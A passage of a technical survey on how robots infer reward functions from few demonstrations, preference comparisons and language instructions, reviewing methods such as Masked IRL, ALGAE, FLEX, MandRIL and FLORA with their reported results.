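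In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) apply this idea when nobody has supplied a list of features and the reward changes over time. They write the reward at each time step as one column of a table. If every column is a weighted sum of the same two features, the table has a *rank* of 2, however many columns it has. They look for the lowest-rank table that still explains the person's behaviour, and read the features from it. Minimising the rank directly is very hard, so they minimise a related quantity, the nuclear norm, which a computer can handle efficiently.

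The method can separate features only because their weights change. If the reward stayed the same, all the columns would be identical and the method would return a single feature, the reward itself.

In a 5-by-5 grid, the simulated agent's interest in a home cell and a water cell rose and fell over 50 steps. The method recovered both features. When the researchers blocked some routes, the learned reward still produced nearly optimal behaviour and did better than two earlier methods. For that test, the method used the agent's exact policy instead of a sample of demonstrations.

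Shehab and colleagues also developed a method that looks for the reward with the fewest changes over time, and tested how much data it needs. It found all five changes in the reward with 8 million demonstrations, but only about one with 200,000. Assuming the reward is simple resolves much of the ambiguity, but this method also needs a very precise estimate of the person's behaviour, so it couldn't learn from a few demonstrations with a mug.

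### Accurate rewards that lead to bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a learned reward can fail badly even when it passes the usual tests. They trained neural networks on preference comparisons instead of demonstrations. A computer generated the comparisons from a known reward, so they contained no human error, and the networks' inputs included everything the reward depended on. The table shows how often a robot succeeded when it optimised the learned reward.

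| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Robot using the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

With the most data, the learned rewards predicted between 93% and 98% of new comparisons correctly, but those comparisons involved the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. A robot optimising a reward searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, which can take it into situations the data never covered. In the first task, the arm folded up and spun rapidly. This scored 45 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for a policy that usually reached the target.

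Surplus features caused the spinning. Fast movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the network learned to assign higher rewards to speed. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds, performance rose almost in proportion to the number removed. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, surplus features had only increased the number of demonstrations needed, but here 67 times as much data barely helped.

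Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, because the misleading feature was relevant. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from in front of the patient's face. The network learned that the spoon should go as far as possible in the direction of the mouth, when it could have learned that the spoon should be close to the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the patient's face and behind their head.

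Missing features were just as harmful. In a separate feeding experiment, a robot trained with a reward network that couldn't observe the food succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network could. The robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. So a robot may be able to perform a task without a feature it would need to learn the goal.

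For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network helped much. The network received all the positions and forces that define a scratch, but it didn't learn to combine them. Adding one feature that recorded whether a scratch had happened greatly improved performance.

For a simulated running robot whose reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, however, larger datasets did produce a learned reward that correctly preferred good running. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar error in agents that learn from a given reward. In a video game where the coin was always on the right, agents could learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. Demonstrations are probably no less prone to this kind of error than comparisons, because a few good demonstrations of carrying a mug cover even fewer situations than the hundreds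 of good and bad attempts that Tien and colleagues used.

### Describing features in words

Recent methods still learn features separately from their weights but replace much of the physical teaching with language. Hwang and colleagues use the user's instruction to identify which parts of the state should affect the reward. Their method needs up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that used instructions only as an extra input.

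*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets the user correct the features in words over several rounds. The method then learns the weights from demonstrations, using the same weighted sum and maximum entropy principle as before. A user who sees the arm pass over the laptop can say what is wrong, which is much quicker than recording ten traces. But such a remark leaves out how far the mug should stay from the laptop, which a trace shows directly.

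## Using instructions to decide which features matter

The instruction "Stay away from my laptop" identifies the feature that matters, but not how far away to stay or which way to go around. A demonstrated path shows both. Several recent methods therefore use the instruction to choose the features and the demonstrations to learn their weights or the movement itself.

Often neither the demonstration nor the instruction is clear enough alone. In the original mug example, the user guides the robot's arm to the right, away from the laptop and towards the person, and says only "Stay away." The path could mean that the arm should avoid the laptop or that it should move closer to the person, and the instruction could refer to either the laptop or the person. Only avoiding the laptop fits both the path and the words.

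### Combining a path with an instruction

A learner can use Bayes' rule to treat words as evidence, just as it does a path. It multiplies each goal's prior probability by the chance that someone with that goal would take the path, and by the chance that they would say those words. Suppose the three goals in the table have equal priors, β is 2, and a path scores 1 if it serves the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that 30% of people who want the arm to avoid something would say just "Stay away", compared with 1% of people who want the mug close by.

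| Goal | Probability from the path alone | From the words alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Avoid the person | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Stay near the person | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant called CLIPS that combines evidence in this way. CLIPS models the user as someone who has a goal, plans what the user and the assistant should each do, and mentions a few important steps of that plan. For each possible plan, a language model estimates how likely the user would be to express those steps in the words they used. CLIPS can then infer the steps that the user didn't mention. In one puzzle, the user asks for a red key but needs two to reach a gem, and the assistant fetches both.

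The assistant has to leave its own actions out of the evidence about the user's goal. If it had stood still so far and counted that as part of the user's plan, it could conclude that the goal required no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which the user wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems such as setting a table. The results table shows the average probability the assistant assigned to the user's true goal.

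| Problems | Words and actions | Words alone | Actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem puzzles | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Household tasks | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so the actions alone helped very little. But the actions were incomplete demonstrations, and some problems included none. The researchers also varied how much the words and actions revealed, so the size of the advantage depends partly on how they designed the problems.

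CLIPS evaluates every possible goal, which is feasible with four gems or a dozen chores but not with many more goals and plans. In those larger problems, an instruction can still help by simplifying the description of the scene before the robot starts learning.

### Keeping only the relevant objects

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced *language-guided abstraction*, which builds a state abstraction for each task in three steps.

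1. The system describes the scene in words, as a list of objects with their colours and positions.
2. A language model, GPT-4 in the experiments, reads the instruction and decides which types of object and which colours are relevant.
3. The system turns this selection back into an image, with a 1 for every pixel that belongs to a relevant object and a 0 for every other pixel.

The robot then learns by behaviour cloning, using the simplified image instead of the camera image. If the instruction is to sweep a block without touching a pan, the image includes both the block and the pan, so the demonstrations have to show which one to push.

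If a flower stood beside the block in every demonstration, a policy trained on camera images might learn to move towards the flower. Using the instruction to simplify the images removes the flower, so the policy can't learn this spurious correlation, even without further demonstrations in which the flower is somewhere else.

The researchers tested the method with a simulated arm on 13 tasks that involved picking up, rotating or sweeping objects. The tasks used 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures, and the targets included "something to drink water out of" and a consonant in a warm colour. The researchers trained policies on 10 to 50 demonstrations. At every number of demonstrations, policies trained on simplified images succeeded more often than policies that received the full image and the instruction. In another test with 50 demonstrations, the policies trained on simplified images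 also performed better when the objects had new colours or an extra object appeared.

In one study, 18 participants selected the relevant features twice, once from scratch and once by correcting a list that the language model had filled in. Correcting the list took significantly less time, and the resulting policies performed about equally well. Policies based on the uncorrected list also performed about equally well, so the language model's general knowledge was enough for these tasks.

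Because the policy receives only the simplified image, it can respond to an instruction that wasn't in its training data. Peng and colleagues trained policies on requests such as "Bring me a tomato" and "Bring me an apple", then tested them on "Bring me a fruit". The language model identifies which objects are fruit, so the policy doesn't need to have been trained on that word.

They also taught a Spot robot, which has four legs and an arm, to bring fruit to a person and to throw away a drink, using one demonstration for each task. After someone steered it to throw away a soda can, the robot could throw away a water bottle with other objects on the table. The researchers report that it did both tasks consistently, but they don't give a success rate. The policy had relatively little to learn because it produced a short sequence of ready-made actions, such as grasping at a point, moving and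 letting go. One demonstration might not be enough to teach a new way of gripping.

The method works only with features that a vision system can pick out in an image and that people can name. The simulator supplied the outline and name of every object, so the simulation results don't include recognition errors. Most of the Spot robot's failures occurred when the vision system found an object but couldn't describe it properly. Features such as the relative position of two objects are harder to put into a list of objects, and features of a whole movement don't appear in a single image.

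If the language model leaves out something important, the policy can't learn about it from the simplified image. A more cautious version gives the policy the original image as well. In tests, it also handled changed scenes better than ordinary cloning.

### Finding preferences the user didn't mention

If a user tells a robot to throw away a can and doesn't mention a drill on the floor, language-guided abstraction would probably remove the drill from the image, even if the user wanted the robot to walk around it. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for unstated preferences like this one by comparing pairs of demonstrations.

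Suppose the user steers the robot straight across a shirt on the floor in one demonstration and around a drill in another. When simplified using the instruction alone, both scenes contain only a can and a bin. If the paths differ by more than a set threshold, the system infers that the user cares about something they haven't mentioned. It then gives a language model descriptions of both scenes, but not of the movements, which are hard to put into words, and asks what preference could explain the different paths.

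The language model proposes explanations, such as "avoid electronics", and gives each a probability. The system uses the most likely explanation to build a new simplified image that includes the drill. After such demonstrations, a Spot robot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers, though the demonstrations had included neither.

In simulation, the researchers tested nine preferences, such as picking only ripe tomatoes or keeping away from a hot stove. They used 20 demonstrations for each, ten with the relevant feature and ten without it. The method did better than language-guided abstraction overall, but the improvement was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences. The researchers tested each policy in only five scenes, so the evidence for the other five preferences is weak.

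A language model can guess that people avoid hot stoves, but not which food is someone's favourite. The system therefore asks the user when the probabilities of its explanations are spread too evenly, which it defines as an entropy of 1.0 or more. It would ask if four explanations were equally likely, but not if one had a probability of 90% and two others had 5% each. In a study with 12 participants, policies based on users' answers did better than policies based on guesses. Participants also found describing a preference much less effort than editing a list of features.

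Comparing demonstrations requires at least two, and they must differ in a useful way. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, instead compare a demonstration with the path that the robot would choose on its own. Their method, called ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current reward.
2. A language model compares this path with the demonstration, names one missing feature that could explain the difference, and writes code to calculate it.
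3. Maximum entropy IRL estimates the weights from the demonstrations, with the new feature included.
4. The robot plans again, and stops if its path is close enough to the demonstration.

A robot with no feature for laptops would plan a path straight over one. If the user's demonstration went around the laptop, the language model could propose distance from the laptop as the missing feature. The demonstrations would then determine that feature's weight.

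The researchers tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying a mug, with one feature missing at a time. The table shows the results when the mug had a new destination. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible path under the true reward to 1 for the best.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model chooses features and weights | IRL on raw states | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
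| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Orientation of the mug | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

IRL on the raw 97-number states did no better than a random path. ALGAE clearly did best for the laptop but had no advantage for distance from the person. The language model that chose both features and weights often included irrelevant features. This was a bigger problem on a real Spot robot in a cluttered room, where ALGAE's lead was larger with three demonstrations per task.

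However, ALGAE used the true features to decide when the robot's path was close enough to the demonstration, and a robot in a home wouldn't have access to them. Peng and colleagues suggest that a user could judge the path instead, but they didn't test this.

ALGAE also gives the language model its paths as long lists of numbers. *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) instead shows a model images of the demonstration, and again uses IRL to set the weights. With five demonstrations of a simulated arm opening a cabinet, the method scored 0.36, compared with 0.40 for a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward. When the researchers replaced the images with lists of numbers, the score fell to zero. The demonstrations came from trained policies, and each score is the best of three runs, so the method may be less reliable with human demonstrations and a single attempt.

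### One reward model for many instructions

A robot that serves many users can also learn one reward model that takes the instruction as an input. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in simulated houses, with commands such as "go to the fruit bowl" and "move the cup to the bathroom". A neural network receives the command and a view from the robot's position, and outputs a reward. They used maximum causal entropy IRL to train this single network on demonstrations of all the tasks.

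The route to a fruit bowl is different in every house, but a reward for seeing one nearby can stay the same. A reward model should therefore transfer to new houses better than a policy that maps commands directly to movements. Fu and colleagues trained both on 1,004 tasks, using ten demonstrations per task for the reward model and training the policy to copy the exact best actions.

| Method | Success on training tasks | New tasks in the same houses | New houses |
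|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward network trained on the true rewards | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

The learned reward transferred much better, but in these tests the robot had a complete model of the new house and could calculate the best route. When it had to learn by trial and error with the same reward, its success rate in new houses was 8.0%, about the same as the cloned policy's. One common error was that the learned reward credited the robot for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

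The method could not resolve ambiguous commands. If a house had two beds, "move the cup to the bed" could refer to either one, and the robot couldn't ask which one the user meant.

### Penalising irrelevant details

Masked IRL, which Hwang and colleagues developed for the mug task in November 2025, builds on this kind of reward model. The network uses the instruction to rescale and shift each of the 19 numbers that describe a state, then calculates a reward. In principle, it could learn to ignore the person's position when the instruction is about the laptop. But if the person always sat on the opposite side of the table, a reward based on the person would fit the demonstrations equally well, so training on the demonstrations alone would not favor a reward based on the laptop.

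Masked IRL uses a *relevance mask*, a list of 19 ones and zeros. For each demonstration, GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and marks each number as relevant (one) or irrelevant (zero). For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has ones for the three coordinates of the robot's hand and the three of the laptop, and zeros for the other 13 numbers.

During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and checks whether the reward changes. The *masking loss* adds up these changes:

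L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here ℓ is the instruction, m_j is the mask's entry for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state after adding noise to that number. The factor (1 − m_j) is zero for relevant numbers, so the reward can depend on them without any penalty. The full training objective is

L = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

L_IRL measures how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations, and λ sets how much the masking loss counts.

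Suppose the network has wrongly learned that the mug should stay near the person. Adding noise changes the person's recorded position, and the reward for the same mug position falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The instruction was about the laptop, so the person's position shouldn't affect the reward, and the 0.3 difference is added to the masking loss. A reward based on the laptop would fit the demonstrations just as well without this penalty.

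The noise has a similar effect to moving the person in a new demonstration, without taking any of the user's time. But it relies on the language model to correctly mark the person's position as irrelevant. The benefit also depends on how many features the user cares about. If a preference involves all five features, all 19 numbers are relevant, and a correct mask adds no penalty.

### When the mask is wrong

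A simpler approach would be to set the irrelevant numbers to zero before they reach the network. If the mask is correct, this also prevents the reward from depending on them. But if the language model wrongly marks the laptop's coordinates as irrelevant, the network receives the same three zeros wherever the laptop is. More demonstrations can't teach it to avoid the laptop, just as they couldn't help the previous section's learner, which had no laptop feature.

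With the masking loss, the network still receives the laptop's coordinates. Using them adds a penalty, but if the demonstrations clearly show that the laptop matters, the improvement in fit can outweigh that penalty. The network also learns from many instructions at once, so correct masks for other instructions can teach it what laptop coordinates mean.

The opposite mistake is less serious in both approaches. If the mask wrongly marks the person's position as relevant, the network can use an irrelevant input, but more varied demonstrations can still correct the reward.

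Hwang and colleagues compared the approaches by having each reward model choose the better of two paths. With perfect masks, both deleting the irrelevant numbers and penalising their use did better than giving the network only the instruction. With masks from GPT-4o, Masked IRL kept its advantage, but deletion performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The researchers think deletion removed information the network needed, which would explain why more demonstrations didn't help.

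The model that used only the instruction needed an average of 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to perform comparably, though the paper's abstract gives this figure as a maximum. Deleting the numbers required up to 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL.

### What five or ten demonstrations rely on

Masked IRL generalised well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. At the fastest recording rate in the first section, a user could give five demonstrations in four minutes. But the reward model was first trained on data covering 40 other preferences, which would take more than five hours to record by hand. Hwang and colleagues generated this data in simulation, then fine-tuned the model on 30 new preferences.

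The new preferences were also closely related to the old ones. All 242 possible preferences use the same five features, and each feature matters in 162 of them. In a random sample of 40 preferences, each feature would matter in about 27. A new user might want an unfamiliar combination, such as keeping the mug near the table but away from the person's face, but the model's training would already have included many examples of each feature. The results don't show how many demonstrations the model would need for a feature missing from its training, such as distance from a sleeping cat.

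### Working out what "stay away" means

If the instruction is vague, the language model may produce the wrong mask. "Stay away", for example, doesn't specify whether the person, the laptop or the table matters. Masked IRL therefore first clarifies the instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. The shortest path represents what the robot might do if it had no preference to follow.

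The table gives invented average distances for the original mug example.

| Object | Distance on the shortest path | Distance on the demonstrated path |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10 cm | 35 cm |
| Person | 50 cm | 25 cm |
| Table | 20 cm | 20 cm |

The user moved the mug away from the laptop and towards the person, so "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the laptop". With the same path, "Stay close" would probably mean "Stay close to the person". If the user said only "Laptop", the movement away from it would suggest that they wanted to avoid it.

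A language model (GPT-5 in these experiments) makes this comparison from the recorded positions. If several interpretations fit, it can return them all, and the method trains on each one. The model then uses the clarified instructions to produce the masks.

This assumes that the user left the shortest path because of the object they mentioned. A user who went right out of habit, or wrongly thought the arm couldn't reach the left side, would produce the same distances. The clarified instruction would express a preference that the user may not have.

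Hwang and colleagues tested the clarification on six simple preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions left out the object, and others left out whether to stay close to it or away from it. On average, 76.4% of the clarifications included the correct meaning. The language model rarely offered more than one interpretation, with an average of 1.12.

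The researchers also measured the precision and recall of the resulting masks. *Precision* is the share of the numbers marked as relevant that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask marks.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Clarification made the masks more selective. Recall fell slightly, although the paper describes all the scores as improving. The drop is small enough to be chance. Even clear instructions led to masks that included some irrelevant numbers. The scores cover only preferences with a single feature, so they don't show how often the language model leaves a feature out when a user cares about four or five.

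For new preferences, clarified instructions improved every method. Masked IRL with clarified instructions chose the better path 21.4% more often than the instruction-only model with ambiguous instructions. That comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the researchers trained the reward models on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

### Results on a real robot

For the tests on a real robot arm, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations. These demonstrations covered 50 preferences, each shown twice in each of 12 arrangements of the objects. The researchers then tested the reward models on new preferences without further training, so the instructions were the models' only information about those preferences.

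Each model scored a set of recorded paths and chose the one with the highest score. Under the true reward, Masked IRL's choices had an average policy loss 44.8% lower than the instruction-only model's when a language model supplied the masks. Perfect masks reduced the loss by 59.4%, so the language model's masks gave about three quarters of that improvement.

Choosing from recorded paths is easier than planning a new one. The robot arm in the previous section learned to spin rapidly because it could search for any movement with a high score. A set of sensible recorded paths contains few opportunities for that kind of error, so these results don't show whether the masking loss would prevent it.

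### Correcting features as new situations arise

A robot that has learned the right features for one situation may need different ones later. For example, a user who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" probably wants the robot to keep coffee away from a phone too, but the robot may not have encountered a phone yet. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a system called FLEX that makes up to three changes to the robot's features in response to each spoken or written correction.

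FLEX first checks whether the existing features cover the correction, and if not, it adds a new one, such as distance from the laptop. It then looks for a more general purpose behind the correction and can broaden the feature to include all electronics. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. This order lets it broaden a newly added feature before removing any.

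The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in a grid world, where each scenario required different changes. A score of 1 again means the best possible behaviour.

| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE, which only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Start with a long list and remove features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
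| Let a language model rewrite the list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Broadening a feature made the biggest difference. A robot whose features cover only laptops can behave perfectly until a phone appears, and the original demonstrations may not include any phones for it to learn from.

The researchers also gave a simulated arm a series of five corrections, changing the objects between corrections. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept doing well on earlier and later scenes. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they added unnecessary features.

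In a user study, 12 people watched the arm in simulation and typed corrections in their own words. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. The researchers then combined those corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward. However, the researchers had chosen the preferences for the participants, so the study shows that people can express a given preference in words, but not that they would notice and describe all their own.

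FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, so it works best for widely shared preferences. If a user wants the robot to avoid one old laptop but doesn't mind coffee near a rugged phone, broadening the feature to all electronics would be a mistake. FLEX uses corrections only to decide which features matter. If the user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX does not use "even further", and the robot has to learn the right distance from demonstrations.

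## Prior knowledge from earlier tasks and pretrained models

FLEX can extend a correction about a laptop to phones because its language model learned about electronics during pretraining. A robot can also learn from its own earlier tasks. In both cases, the learner starts with some goals more probable than others, so it has less to learn from the demonstrations.

The mug calculations so far used an equal prior for every goal. Suppose there are 242 possible preferences, and each demonstration makes the right one 7.4 times as likely relative to every other. The learner then needs five demonstrations to become 95% sure. If earlier users only ever wanted ten of the 242, it needs three.

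A learner can also use a prior to choose between goals that fit the demonstrations equally well. In the original mug scene, a user who wants to protect the laptop and a user who wants the mug nearby take the same path. The learner will choose whichever goal was more common in past experience, which is probably right for most users. But someone first has to collect that experience.

### A starting point that adapts quickly

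*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) uses *meta-learning*, which trains a learner on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. The paper's method, MandRIL, searches for good initial weights for a neural network that calculates rewards.

1. It takes an earlier task and splits the demonstrations into two groups.
2. It starts from a shared set of network parameters, θ, and adjusts them slightly to explain the first group.
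3. It measures how well the adjusted network explains the second group, and changes θ to improve that result.
4. It repeats this across all the earlier tasks.

The adjustment in the second step is

φ = θ − α∇L(θ)

where L is the maximum entropy IRL error on the first group, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. For a new task, the learner starts from θ, takes up to 20 such steps on the new demonstrations, and outputs the adjusted reward network.

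With only a few steps, the reward can't move far from its starting point, θ. For simple models, this is equivalent to Bayes' rule with a bell-shaped prior centred on θ. Xu and colleagues call this equivalence a coarse approximation for deep networks.

MandRIL's starting point only has to work well after fine-tuning, whereas a more obvious approach fits one reward to all the earlier tasks and then fine-tunes it. If half of all users want the mug near the laptop and half want it far away, the best single reward ignores the laptop. MandRIL's starting point can still represent the laptop's position without favouring either preference.

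The researchers tested both approaches in simulated houses like the ones Fu and colleagues used, but without instructions. The earlier data covered 1,004 tasks, and each new task came with five demonstrations. The table shows success rates.

| Method | Moving an object, same houses | Navigation, same houses | Moving an object, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
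| One reward for all earlier tasks, then fine-tuned | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| Reward learned from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

MandRIL outperformed learning from scratch by 8 to 10 points when the agent had to move an object, but by only 1 to 3 points on navigation. Fine-tuning a shared reward did worse than learning from scratch. The paper gives MandRIL an overall rate of 77.3% in the same houses, but its rates on the two kinds of task should average about 72%, judging by the mix of tasks that the other methods' totals imply.

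In a second test, the learner had to infer rewards from images of a small map, where an agent walks to one object, avoids two others and prefers dirt to grass. With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL did much better than learning from scratch, which caught up at about 20 demonstrations.

Suppose five demonstrations with MandRIL work as well as 20 without it, which saves 15 per new task. If each of the 1,000 earlier map tasks took five demonstrations, it would take about 330 new tasks to save as many demonstrations as the earlier tasks used. Collecting the earlier data could be worthwhile for a company that sells thousands of robots, but not for one household.

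### Practising tasks instead of watching them

The BASIS agent in *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) needs no earlier demonstrations. It first practises several tasks in a simulator by trial and error, with a known reward for each. It learns features φ that all the tasks share and a separate list of weights w for each task, so that w · φ predicts that task's reward.

The agent also learns *successor features*, written ψ, which add up the features it can expect from a given state and action onwards:

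ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ · ψ(s′, a′)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. These sums resemble Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, but they start from any state and action instead of the beginning of a path. The value of an action is w · ψ(s, a), so the agent can estimate values for a new goal by changing the weights w.

When someone demonstrates a new goal, the agent starts with the average of its weights w from earlier tasks. It then adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions more probable under the softmax, while a second term keeps ψ consistent with the features, which stay fixed. The output is a reward function and a policy.

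In one test, the agent practised picking red, orange and green fruit as three separate tasks. The demonstrator then picked 80% red fruit and 20% orange fruit. The agent had never practised this mixture, but it already had features for both colours. Two driving tests used ten practice tasks.

Abdulhai and colleagues report inferring rewards accurately from fewer than 100 trajectories. They compared BASIS with an imitation method, a conventional IRL method and a version of IRL pretrained on demonstrations of other tasks. In the fruit task, BASIS predicted rewards better after 100 demonstrations than the others did after 1,000. On a simulated highway, it outperformed them after one demonstration.

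Acting on the reward took far more data. Even after 10,000 demonstrations, the fruit-picking policy scored 15 points below the expert's 40. It still passed the alternatives' final results with less than a third of the demonstrations. The prior only partly explains this lead, because a version with successor features but no practice matched or beat all three alternatives in the fruit and highway tasks, though it did poorly on a more complex roundabout.

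Practice in a simulator takes less human time than giving demonstrations, but someone has to choose relevant tasks and write a reward for each. These rewards are easier to write than the driving reward that Abbeel and Ng wanted, since they only have to cover the right features, not match any particular user's weights.

### Proposing goals as programs

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) gets its prior from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The robot receives one to three demonstrations and reconstructs each scene as a set of objects with shapes and positions. The vision-language model then generates possible goals as short Python programs.

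One such program might represent the goal "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". It finds the utensils in any scene, sorts them by size, and returns a list of subgoals and constraints. A planner can turn that list into movements, even in a new kitchen with different utensils.

The planner also rejects any program that a demonstration doesn't satisfy. For the remaining programs, it compares the person's strategy with other ways to reach the same goal. If the person took a detour when a direct route was available, they probably had another subgoal along the way.

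The score also favours programs that rule out most of the other things the person could easily have done. Suppose only 2% of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keep the mug upright throughout. If the person keeps it upright, the demonstration is about 50 times as likely under "on the coaster, kept upright" as under "on the coaster".

The vision-language model receives the scores and the reasons programs failed, then proposes better programs. After several rounds, the robot uses the highest-scoring program to plan its movements in the new scene.

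Zandonati and colleagues compared this approach with the same kind of model revising its programs without the planner's scores. The table shows success rates on simulated two-dimensional tasks in new scenes.

| Task | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without planner scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging objects | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| Arranging objects | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| Arranging objects by more complex rules | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |

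Two extra demonstrations added 28 points with the planner's scores but only 4 without them. The scores rule out programs that merely sound plausible, and each new demonstration can rule out more of them.

On four long sorting and tidying tasks with a real robot arm, the method found the correct program for three after one demonstration. Three demonstrations didn't help with the fourth. In new scenes, the planned behaviour succeeded 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three, compared with 10% after three when the researchers removed the planner's scores. The abstract gives a smaller lead of 28 points, which seems to be over a stronger variant. These rates don't include physical failures, such as dropped objects.

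### Using demonstrations of related tasks

MandRIL needs the environments of its earlier tasks as well as the demonstrations, because it has to work out the best behaviour under each reward it tries. A company may have recordings of robots cleaning a hundred homes without being able to recreate those homes. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, therefore use only the recordings, and let the robot practise the new task. Their method, MPG, splits the reward into two parts:

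R(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ · [p(s) − p(s′)]

The first part, d, is the estimated probability that an expert at this task would take action a in state s. A network learns this estimate by comparing demonstrations of many tasks. Actions from the same task count as correct examples, and actions from other tasks or from the robot's own attempts as incorrect ones.

The second part guides the robot after a mistake. The function p estimates how many steps the robot is from a state an expert would visit, with each step counting as 0.001. In the experiments, λ was 100, so moving one step closer added 0.1 to the reward. A robot that has dropped a block can therefore earn reward for moving back towards the block, even if no demonstration shows a dropped block.

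Liu and Zhang tested MPG on nine navigation and manipulation tasks, with 2 to 25 demonstrations each. The robot also had 200 demonstrations for each of three or ten related tasks. MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best of nine other methods on each task. In block stacking, it succeeded 61.6% of the time with 25 demonstrations, compared with 25.9% for the next best method.

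For block stacking, success improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but not when it rose from four to eight. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, MPG no longer had a clear advantage over ordinary methods.

MPG also has to relearn its reward alongside each new policy, so nobody can use a learned reward to train another robot from scratch. This removes one of the main reasons to infer a reward.

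### Using pretrained models instead of related tasks

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses five demonstrations and no data from related tasks. In its method, FLORA, pretrained vision models track how objects move relative to each other. A language model writes a program that turns these movements into a measure of progress, and an automatic search sets the numbers in the program, such as distance thresholds. The language model then revises the program based on how well it fits the demonstrations, including two that the search doesn't use.

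The table shows successes out of 20 attempts on a real robot arm. ReWiND is a reward model trained on both the demonstrations and a large collection of robot data. The last column shows results using only a signal for success or failure.

| Task and practice time | FLORA | ReWiND | Success signal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box, 20 minutes | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Insert a peg, 20 minutes | 20 | 5 | 0 |
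| Unscrew a bulb, 60 minutes | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a new box, 30 minutes | 17–18 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the original box from a new camera angle, 30 minutes | 15 | 2 | 0 |

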